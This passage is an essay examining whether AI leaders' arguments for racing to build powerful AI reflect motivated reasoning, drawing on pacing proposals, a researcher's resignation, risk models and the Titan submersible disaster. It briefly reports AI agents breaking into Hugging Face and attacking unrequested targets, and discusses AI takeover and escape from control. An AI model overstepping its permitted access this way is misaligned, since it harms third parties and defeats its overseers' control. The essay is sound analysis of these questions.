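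But the word "anyway" leaves out how soon AI will arrive and how many companies will race to build it. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff then left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk later started xAI, so Google ended up with three competitors. Some of this would have happened without OpenAI, but probably not as quickly.

The argument also depends on an invalid step from "no company can stop this alone" to "nobody can stop this". If each of four companies carries on only because the other three would, each is right about the others, but all four could agree to stop or slow down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by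 a year. They think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but a delay that long would still contradict the claim that AI will advance the same way whatever companies do.

### "Better us than them"

Altman meant Google by "them". Musk agreed, and wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries mainly about dictatorships. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that not building AI could simply leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

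This argument appeals to a leader's wish for power and status, and to his belief that he is more responsible than his rivals. It also helps win over politicians, who are more likely to support a company that is keeping their country ahead of China.

The best case for building AI before someone worse does is that builders differ. A company that tests its models and answers to courts and a free press seems safer than one that does neither. An authoritarian government with far better AI than anyone else might become almost impossible to remove.

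However, being more careful than a rival isn't enough to justify joining the race. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built very powerful AI first, and a reckless rival would have a 20% chance. If the careful company stays out, the rival wins and the risk is 20%. If it competes, it has an even chance of winning, but the competition makes both companies hurry, which raises their risks to 15% and 30%. The overall risk is then

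0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%

so the careful company has made the world less safe, although it is twice as careful as its rival. It would have to win more than two-thirds of the time to do any good. These numbers are invented, but a leader who uses the argument needs some idea of the real ones. He has to judge how much safer his company is, how likely it is to win and how much it speeds up everyone else. Founders tend to overrate their own companies, so they will probably be too optimistic about at least the first two.

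The argument about competition with China depends on how close the race is. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) assumes that going slower would be safer and asks whether the United States would lose its lead by doing so. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, the American company could match its counterpart's pace using less than a third of its own computing power (1 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 29%) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

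Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its computing power or American export controls failing. The lead also means little if Chinese spies can steal the models, which is a reason to spend time on security. The argument seems a good answer to a leader who says China makes any slowdown impossible, but it doesn't help one whose real fear is another company in San Francisco.

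### "We have to be at the frontier to make AI safer"

Amodei (2026) set out the main justification for Anthropic in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. The idea, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is that a careful company develops safety methods others can copy and shows that caution can be good for business. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

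The "race to the top" argument makes commercial success part of the safety plan. Amodei thinks the race works better if you are the leading company, so anything that helps Anthropic win customers can also count as good for the world. Similarly, OpenAI says Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but the founders realised in early 2017 that their mission would take billions of dollars a year.

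Both companies may have been right. Safety researchers need to study the most capable models, which are very expensive. Other companies are also more likely to copy a successful competitor than to copy a charity.

Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both. If Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, this does more harm than good. Amodei also says that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading. Amodei's evidence from hiring may also be weaker than it sounds. Mowshowitz points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so other companies could get a false idea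 of what candidates care about.

### "Slowing down earlier would have achieved little"

In his September essay Amodei called for companies to slow down, but he also defended not slowing down earlier. He wrote that slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

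This view is convenient for Anthropic, which became enormously valuable in the years when slowing down was supposedly pointless. It is also quite plausible, because researchers learn most from models that show the behaviour they are worried about, so a month of research may well be worth more now than in 2023. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) gives a different reason for doubting a full pause: developers might have to start again later from a worse position.

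But people could have used the time for more than experiments on models. Governments could have written rules and begun talking to each other, and companies could have protected their models from theft and arranged for outside checks. Amodei now wants much of this, and some of it takes years.

The argument can also be repeated indefinitely. By 2029 the models of 2026 may look like bacteria too, and someone could say that slowing down in 2026 would have been a waste. To his credit, Amodei says the time has now come, so readers can check whether he acts on it.

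### "The risk is small"

Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has no worries about AI wiping out humanity. He also wasn't troubled by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has argued against slowing down and advised "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

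Huang sells the chips that companies use to build AI, and LeCun's company would have to follow any rules that resulted from the warnings. Amodei's more moderate position also suits him. He accepts that the risks are serious, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and says Amodei has to believe it because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Even if Amodei does have to believe it, he could still be right.

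Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to identify the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun, one of the guests, expected people to develop AI gradually and to find countermeasures as problems came up, as they have with earlier technologies. He also expected people's own AI assistants to block attempts to manipulate them with AI, much as a spam filter blocks spam, and new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

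Another guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argued that there is no second chance after extinction. Keeping a superhuman AI safe forever would mean keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done.

Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology and that both considered extinction unacceptable. The two disagreed about questions whose answers no one can check yet, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to recover from failures. On Kunda's account, wishes can influence beliefs most on questions like these.

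They can't wait indefinitely for an answer, but the Hugging Face incident offers an early test. LeCun says the agents did what people had asked them to do. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and that milder incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Even if LeCun is right that such failures are "totally preventable", companies with strong reasons to prevent them failed to do so.

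### Admitting the danger and carrying on

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but not fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

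Coxon's former colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

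This is hard to explain as denial. In Bénabou's model, people put bad news out of their minds, but Hubinger publicly put a number on the bad news. If people at Anthropic hold self-serving beliefs, these are more likely to be about what would happen if the company stopped. Coxon described such a belief when he wrote that people there don't trust anyone else to be careful, so they conclude they have to build AI themselves even though it is dangerous.

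Whether Hubinger should stay at Anthropic depends on how the company changes the risk, which he puts at 10%. If the risk would be 12% without Anthropic, he has an excellent reason to work there, but if it would be 9%, he should leave. Nobody has measured this difference. Hubinger's colleagues know more about it than most people, but they also have a personal stake in the answer.

The AI leaders could still be right. Stanciuc describes them as trapped rather than hypocritical, because if one company stops, the lead goes to whoever worries least. The blogger paddo is less forgiving, and points out that Amodei agreed with Coxon only about the danger. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei wrote in an essay published the day before the CNN interview that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

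Coxon's evidence has limits. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, but was afraid it would. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. This is close to an eyewitness account of motivated reasoning, though a tentative one.

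Readers can believe Coxon's account of what people at the two companies think without accepting his forecast. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that humanity could be gone by 2030, but thinks Coxon was in a good position to report those people's beliefs.

### Did the belief come before the interest?

Outsiders can judge only indirectly whether self-interest shaped a leader's belief. They can check whether the leader held the belief before standing to gain from it, whether people with nothing to gain from it share it, whether the leader makes sacrifices for it, and whether the leader asks for equally good evidence on both sides.

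In autumn 2026 many commentators said AI leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI were a trick to boost share prices or bring in rules to keep out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

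Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, grants that the founders' worries are old, but notes that the public was hearing about them again just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares. This was also just after the Hugging Face break-in, so either event could explain the timing.

The dates are much less helpful for testing the belief that these particular people should build AI. Altman made the argument and proposed the project in the same email, so there was no earlier period when he believed the argument without wanting the project. He did see that money could create a conflict of interest, and a month later he suggested to Musk that researchers' financial rewards should be "uncorrelated to what they build" to remove some of it. OpenAI later gave its staff shares in the company, and Coxon still has some.

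In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes him saying, before Anthropic had the leading models, that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. By November 2026 he was explaining the advantages of being the leading company. The industry had changed too, so he may have had good reasons to change his mind, but his new position also suited Anthropic.

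Altman's view of the danger has also changed. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2026, after his own company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he acknowledged that AI could escape human control and argued for pacing (Umoh, 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*). A leader's old worry can fade as the business grows and return when events make it harder to ignore.

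### Do people without the interest agree?

Alexander's other main point is that independent experts are just as worried as the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared LeCun's award, both now campaign about these risks, and Hinton left Google to do so.

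By this standard, Hubinger's estimate isn't unusual. The academics don't own Anthropic shares, though they aren't perfectly neutral, since it is flattering to think that their field could decide the fate of humanity. They have also read many of the same papers, so their 1,580 answers are weaker evidence than 1,580 independent opinions would be.

If such warnings were good for business, one would also expect more executives to give them. In the years after ChatGPT appeared, the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Even LeCun, who thinks the warnings are wrong, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

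All this is good evidence that leaders who warn about AI mean it, but much weaker evidence that they are right to build it. The survey results Alexander cites are about the danger and safety research, not whether OpenAI or Anthropic should exist. If Clifford's shipowner had warned the emigrants that his ship might sink, they would have had less reason to doubt his honesty but still have wanted to know why he was sending it to sea.

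People without a stake disagree about whether AI leaders should keep building. Coxon left the industry, and Bengio says he regrets his life's work, while the economist Tyler Cowen hopes that all the leading companies roughly tie and keep competing. But Cowen is less alarmed than Hubinger, so his support doesn't show that building makes sense if the danger is as great as Hubinger estimates. It would be more useful to ask outsiders who share the leaders' view of the danger whether the leaders should carry on.

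### Do leaders accept costs for what they believe?

Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks that AI leaders are sincere. Drawing on a forthcoming book by Kevin Roose, he describes Amodei, Altman and Musk as fierce rivals, each convinced that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be best off if his own company won. They worry about safety, but even more about losing. As evidence, Cowen points out that the race to invest in computing power has, if anything, intensified despite all the talk of a pause.

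Rahulxyz is harsher, and thinks people should ignore anything the companies say about risk. The same leaders signed a public statement about extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up development. After they endorsed pacing in September 2026, their companies kept releasing more capable models.

We can't tell why a leader calls for an agreement to slow down AI development from the fact that they keep accelerating. A leader who believes that slowing down works only if everybody does it will call for an agreement and keep racing until there is one, but a leader who wants to win and expects the agreement to fail will do the same.

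Support for a coordinated slowdown doesn't rule out self-interest. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It might also save them money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

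Losses that a company takes alone are more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. OpenAI has paused training and cancelled the release of a model, which Parrack estimates set it back by weeks to months. But it did so after its agents had broken into other people's systems, when releasing the model might have hurt the company even more.

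Coxon's sacrifice was clearer, because he left voluntarily two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Still, a sacrifice shows only that a person believes what they say. The mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 also sincerely believed in the housing market, and they were wrong.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general-purpose AI for decades, is less charitable than Cowen about the same people. His *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) describes their sincere worry as "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". In his view, people feel pain when they let down themselves or their group, so they build a self-image that hides it. They then explain their actions in ways that support that self-image. A leader therefore doesn't know how much of his motive is ambition and can't tell us.

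This could well be true, but it would fit almost anything a leader did. Goertzel admits it applies to him too. His title calls Amodei's slowdown "precalculatedly abortive", which sounds more like a scheme than self-deception.

Cowen and Goertzel agree that altruism and ambition currently push these leaders toward the same choices, but they disagree about whether to believe what the leaders say about their motives. The leaders' behaviour can't settle this until altruism and ambition would lead them to different choices. That could happen if, for example, a rival became clearly more careful than Anthropic, and Amodei had to decide whether to help that rival win.

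### Do they ask for equal evidence on both sides?

In 2023, Amodei asked people who wanted to slow AI what they would do with the extra time. That was a fair question, but he should also have to say what the world would lose by waiting. His answer is that he expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

We can compare the two sides roughly. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent every one of those deaths, a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. There are about 8 billion people alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average,

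0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives

even without counting future generations. A one-year delay would therefore be worth it if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and by less than that if AI prevented only some of the deaths. Amodei himself thinks that a year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. The sum comes out differently if a delay would let a more reckless developer take the lead, which is why so much depends on the argument about rivals.

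The standard for stopping is vaguer. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it wasn't possible to build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say in that sentence what would convince him. Someone outside the company might think that having no plan to align superintelligence is already a good reason to stop. Amodei would presumably reply that this is why he wants to slow down and work on one. A leader would be easier to believe if he named the finding that would make him stop before anyone had looked for it.

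LeCun holds his opponents to a standard he doesn't apply to himself. He says many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. He himself runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

### The motives of critics and safety advocates

People who warn about AI can also benefit from their warnings. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and Yudkowsky and Soares are selling a book.

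Yudkowsky does well on the test of dates, since he was on the other side of Amodei's 2013 debate, long before the subject made anyone famous. Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the best examples for the test of costs. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. But he thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. The survey of researchers supports taking the danger seriously, but gives much less support to a figure that high.

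Critics of the companies also tend to be selective about which statements they trust. They point to an AI company's interests when it says it has a risk under control, but often quote its employees as authorities when they say that AI could kill everyone. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause AI development, responded to Coxon's posts by saying that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. There is a decent defence of quoting employees this way, because people rarely invent things that hurt their own side. It works for Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan, which is hard to see as advertising. It works less well for general warnings about how powerful AI will be, because whether those warnings hurt the companies is disputed.

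People who dismiss the warnings may also have a motive, even if they own no shares. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed a July 2026 petition for pacing AI, believes that all the signers he knows are sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suspects that accusations of hidden motives come partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if so many people believed things were this serious. He can't show this, and he is using the same kind of argument he objects to. Still, it is more comfortable to think the warnings are marketing than to think they are sincere.

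Safety advocates have also had convenient beliefs, and these have not always made them more alarmed. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists reasons people in the field gave for not trying to slow AI. One was that coordinating the whole world seemed far too hard, and another was that calling for a slowdown would mean turning on the people building AI, who were "good friends of the AI safety community". A safety researcher who decided that slowing down was hopeless could avoid that conflict.

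## Whether sincerity makes the danger smaller or larger

AI leaders who warn about the danger of their work probably mean it. Honest people still take risks they shouldn't, though many people would sooner trust them with a dangerous technology than trust a liar. A leader who cares about harm to others but underestimates its likelihood may release the same unsafe model as a cynic who knows how likely the harm is but ignores most of it.

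### A cynic and a believer

An example with invented numbers shows how the two differ. Suppose that launching an AI system is worth 8 units to a company's leader, a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and the true chance of disaster is 10%. The expected harm is 10% of 100, or 10 units, which is more than the 8 gained, so the leader shouldn't launch.

The cynic knows that the chance of harm is 10%, but he counts only 5% of the harm, perhaps the part that would fall on him. The expected harm he counts is 0.5, so he launches. The believer counts all the harm but thinks the chance is 5%. He calculates an expected harm of 5, so he launches too.

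Now suppose the law makes the leader bear all the harm, or new evidence raises the believer's estimate to 9%. Each leader will stop if the expected harm he takes into account is more than 8.

| | Cost the cynic sees | Cost the believer sees |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 5 |
| Full liability | 10 | 5 |
| New evidence, no liability | 0.5 | 9 |

Full liability stops a cynic, who knows the risk but would otherwise leave others to bear the harm. It doesn't stop a sincere believer, who already counts all the harm but underestimates how likely it is. Evidence of the real risk would stop the believer, but it wouldn't change the cynic's decision because the cynic already knew the risk.

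Real leaders probably discount the harm and also underestimate its chance. Someone who counts half the harm and puts the chance at 5% sees an expected harm of 2.5. Liability alone would raise this to 5, and the evidence alone would raise it to 4.5, so he would still launch in either case. He would stop only if he faced both, which would raise it to 9.

Liability also has limits. If the cynic's company could pay only 50, he would expect to pay only 5, so he would launch. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A penalty of more than 160 would stop even the believer, since 5% of 160 is 8. But it would also stop a leader who correctly put the risk of a different launch at 6%, even though that launch would do more good than harm.

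The believer is easier to stop only if he takes evidence seriously. Suppose he gives bad news half weight, like the leader in the earlier example with the ten test results. Evidence that should raise his estimate from 5% to 9% then raises it only to about 6.7%, and he launches. Even evidence that would bring a fair person to the true figure of 10% leaves him at about 7%. He would stop only if the evidence were strong enough to move a fair person from 5% to nearly 13%, which is higher than the true danger.

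A believer who dismisses all bad news is harder to stop than the cynic, because ordinary liability doesn't work on him either.

### How sincerity can help

A believer whose risk estimates even loosely track the true risk will refuse the worst gambles. If he always halves the true risk, he will stop once it passes 16%, because his own estimate will then be above 8%. The cynic would launch even if disaster were certain, because 5% of 100 is less than 8.

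The believer is also more willing to pay for safety. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and halves the risk. The believer thinks it will reduce the expected harm from 5 to 2.5, so he buys it. The cynic would save only 0.25, so he doesn't. The precaution really reduces the expected harm from 10 to 5, and the believer's launch is then worth

8 − 2 − 5 = 1

after subtracting all the harm. He is still wrong about the risk, but he has made a harmful launch worthwhile.

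A believer also has a reason to warn his rivals, because he cares about preventing a disaster whoever causes it. If he discovers that his model can get round a common safeguard, he will want other companies to know. A cynic might prefer to let a competitor find out when its own safeguard fails.

Sincere leaders might also find it easier to reach agreements with each other. Some people in online debates about AI safety argue that the heads of AI companies are confused rather than evil. These leaders would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and if AI went well, they would share the benefits even if a rival had built it. On this view they all want the same thing, so explaining the danger to them should be enough.

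Other people in the same debate reply that one group's ideal future might be miserable for another, so rivals can fear each other's success as well as failure. They also point out that the evidence doesn't yet show whether people can control superhuman AI. A government that thinks control is possible will want to get it first.

Sincerity may even make an agreement harder. Two companies that want only money can divide a market between them. But if Cowen is right about Amodei, Altman and Musk, each believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, so compromise is difficult because each thinks a rival's victory would endanger the world.

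### How sincerity can do harm

A liar has to keep the real figures from his staff and auditors and worry about leaks, which limits how many people he can involve. A believer doesn't have this problem, since a whistleblower who copied his private memos would find much the same claims as in his press releases. He also feels no guilt, just as Clifford's shipowner felt none when his ship sailed.

People are also more likely to trust a sincere leader, as the employers in Munich trusted the more confident contestants. He can recruit conscientious people who would refuse to work for a known cynic. They might restrain him, because they are the employees most likely to object or resign. But they would probably do so sooner if they caught him lying than if he made an honest error they shared.

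Someone who believes in a project may carry on after it stops paying, when a cynic will drop it. He may also put in his own money, as the mortgage managers did when they bought homes near the top of the market.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought self-deception was worse than deceiving others. Her essay *Truth and Politics* (1967) retells a medieval story about a sentry who sounded a false alarm as a joke. The townspeople all rushed to defend the walls, and the last to arrive was the sentry himself. Arendt took this to show how hard it is to hold on to anything, true or false, that nobody else believes. The more people a liar convinces, the more likely he is to believe his own story, and he then seems far more trustworthy than a liar who knows he is lying.

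Arendt argued that a cold-blooded liar still knows the truth, which "has found its last refuge in him", so he and the people he deceived can still recover. Someone who has also deceived himself no longer knows the truth. His group will try to protect the false picture, and may then treat members who keep mentioning awkward facts as more dangerous than its real opponents.

The cynic in the illustration is a reason to doubt the first part of this. He knows the true risk exactly and launches anyway, so his knowledge protects nobody. That knowledge helps only if something makes him act on it or reveal it, such as his conscience, the threat of liability or a court order. Arendt's argument is stronger where courts work well, because a court can demand a liar's private estimate, while a self-deceiver has no estimate more accurate than the one he gives publicly.

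Arendt returned to the subject in "Lying in Politics", an essay in The New York Review of Books about the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of its decisions on Vietnam. The intelligence agencies had sent accurate, gloomy reports while officials made optimistic public statements. She thought these officials had reversed the sentry's mistake by deceiving themselves first. They were so sure they could persuade people that they paid no attention when the public remained unconvinced.

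Arendt argues that a person who deceives himself loses contact with the real world, but that it will catch up with him, because "he can remove only his mind from it and not his body".

She didn't think self-deception fully explained the war. Many officials had stopped asking what Vietnam was like and relied on calculations instead. She objected that odds as good as 80 to 20 wouldn't justify an action that might start a general war. Her objection also applies to the illustration of the cynic and the believer, in which a large enough prize would justify a 10% chance of disaster.

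The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar complaint about Amodei. He told an interviewer that there might be a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and added that this left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. By comparison, bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

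Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some AI leaders accept such numbers in the abstract but don't feel them the way they would feel the news that a relative had cancer. Such a leader, neither the cynic nor the believer, could say 10% and act as if it were 1%. New evidence might then change the number he gave without changing what he did. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a guess, and calmness is weak evidence for it, since a surgeon can be calm and still fully understand that the patient may die.

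### The Titan submersible

The believer in the illustration goes ahead even if he has to bear all the harm himself. Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, may have been a real example. On 18 June 2023 he piloted the company's submersible Titan towards the wreck of the Titanic with four other people on board. Its carbon-fibre hull imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing all five.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes years of warnings. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations listed 26 problems with an earlier Titan and asked for more testing of its hull. At a meeting about these concerns, Rush said he wouldn't force people to join his "religion" if they held opposite views. The company fired the director four days later.

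That December, Rush dived alone to 3,939 metres in this first hull. An experienced submersible operator joined a later deep dive and heard noises like gunshots. He warned Rush that the hull might have a defect, but Rush planned more dives to collect data. The director of engineering then refused to approve trips to the Titanic. A pilot soon found a large crack, and the hull was eventually retired. OceanGate dismissed the director of engineering, who testified that his refusal had angered Rush.

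The second hull had only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took people to the Titanic. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as they came up from a dive. Sensors showed that the hull behaved differently under pressure from then on. The change would have been clear if OceanGate had plotted the strain on the hull against depth, but it plotted it against time. The Challenger engineers had made a similar mistake with their data on cold and booster damage.

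The hull had also become much noisier. Rush had repeatedly said that renewed noise after a quiet period would give ample warning of danger, but OceanGate still didn't investigate properly. It left the submersible outdoors for most of a Canadian winter, uncovered for most of that time, although a storage company had offered to cover it for $1,750. Rush left the post of director of engineering vacant for the 2023 season, so there was no director to refuse to approve the dives.

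The company was badly short of money, and Rush had advanced it $1.85 million in the year before the disaster. The Coast Guard attributed his decision to keep diving mainly to financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence.

Rush risked death on every dive, a penalty as severe as any a court could have imposed, yet the risk didn't make him cautious. His willingness to take it may even have made his passengers less cautious, since a chief executive who rides in his own submersible seems to be vouching for it.

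His death doesn't prove that he thought the hull was safe. The Coast Guard left open whether OceanGate had failed to review the worrying data, misunderstood them or wilfully ignored them. The NTSB (2025), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, criticised the company's "flawed analysis" of the data, which sounds more like a misunderstanding. AP's *Faulty engineering led to implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (2025) reports the agency's finding that OceanGate didn't know how durable the Titan was. That ignorance could have come from a mistake or from a preference not to know.

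Rush also misled people about the second hull's record, which the Coast Guard found he had exaggerated by including 49 dives made by the first hull. This doesn't settle what he believed either, and he died before investigators could question him. He might have been so sure the hull was safe that he thought the false number did no harm, or he might have known the hull was dangerous and accepted the risk, as some mountaineers do.

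One disaster also can't show how often personal risk fails to make people careful. Investigators write long reports about chief executives who die in their own machines, but not about those who turn back. Most pilots presumably fly more carefully because they are on board.

The case does refute the idea that people will always be careful when their own lives are at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the similar cases of Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who was killed by one of his own engines in 1930, and Thomas Midgley, who poisoned himself with lead that he insisted was safe.

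AI leaders would die in an AI catastrophe too, which people sometimes find reassuring, but that threat gives them less reason to be careful than Rush had. He could have saved himself by staying ashore, while an AI leader who thinks a rival would build the same system anyway doesn't expect to be any safer if he stops.

### Does sincerity excuse a leader?

How dangerous a person is and how much blame they deserve are different questions. The cynic and the believer both create a 10% chance of disaster. If the believer got his figure from a laboratory he had good reason to trust, he might deserve no blame, but his launch would be as dangerous as the cynic's.

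Clifford thought sincerity was no excuse for the shipowner, because he had no right to believe his ship was safe on the evidence he had. Arendt observed that many people tend to judge cold-blooded lying harshly but tolerate self-deception. She found one of the few exceptions in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where a habitual liar asks a monk how he can be saved, and the monk tells him above all never to lie to himself.

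Modern philosophers call such cases "culpable ignorance", meaning ignorance for which a person is to blame. In a 1983 paper with that title, Holly Smith considered a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He has failed to keep up with his medical journals, so he doesn't know that the treatment is harmful. He means well, so any blame seems to depend on his earlier failure to read. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame only for this failure or also for the injury.

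An AI leader could be in the same position if he cancelled a safety test in March and sincerely called the model safe in June. To decide whether he was to blame, we would need to know why he cancelled it.

Gideon Rosen took this reasoning further in 2003. If the doctor sincerely thought he had no duty to read the journals, we would have to ask whether he was to blame for thinking so, which might depend on a still earlier choice. Rosen argued that blame has to start with someone doing what they knew was wrong. Because we can seldom be sure this happened, we should seldom be confident in blaming people who acted in ignorance. On this view it would be hard to blame most self-deceived leaders, since people can deceive themselves without knowingly doing wrong.

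William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can also be to blame for ignorance that comes from faults such as arrogance or laziness, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. This view seems closer to how most of us judge people, and it would count against a leader who fired those who warned him. But it isn't always clear what we could reasonably have expected. A founder whose staff all agree with her has fewer chances to notice that she is wrong, though she probably chose many of those staff.

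The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that Rush had been negligent, and said that if he had survived they would have recommended referring the case to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Under the relevant statute, a captain or pilot can be guilty if his negligence causes a death, even if he didn't realise there was any danger, but an executive of the company that runs the ship can be guilty only if he knowingly and wilfully allowed the unsafe conditions.

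Rush was both pilot and executive. If he had stayed ashore like Clifford's shipowner, a sincere belief that the hull was sound might have been a good defence.

A rule like this gives executives a reason not to find out too much. American courts partly address this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. But in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court said that the person must have believed the fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Someone who had already convinced himself that there was nothing to find wouldn't meet this test.

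### Good faith and the right to decide

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) treats whether a leader is sincere and who should make the decisions as separate questions. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he doesn't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he still thinks it would be a mistake to let Amodei's industry shape its own regulation.

Karpf's main reason is that good intentions can go wrong in predictable ways when a lot of money is involved. Amodei called for slowing down while his company, Anthropic, was preparing to go public. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which could change them if they got in its way. Amodei compared one of them, a plan to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, to bank supervision. Karpf points out that the government requires bank supervisors and that the threat of large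 fines supports their work.

Going public is weak evidence that Amodei cares more about money than about safety, since he could think Anthropic needs the money to carry out its mission. A proposal that helps Anthropic may also help everyone else. Karpf is too confident in saying that history shows exactly how it turns out when an industry shapes its own rules.

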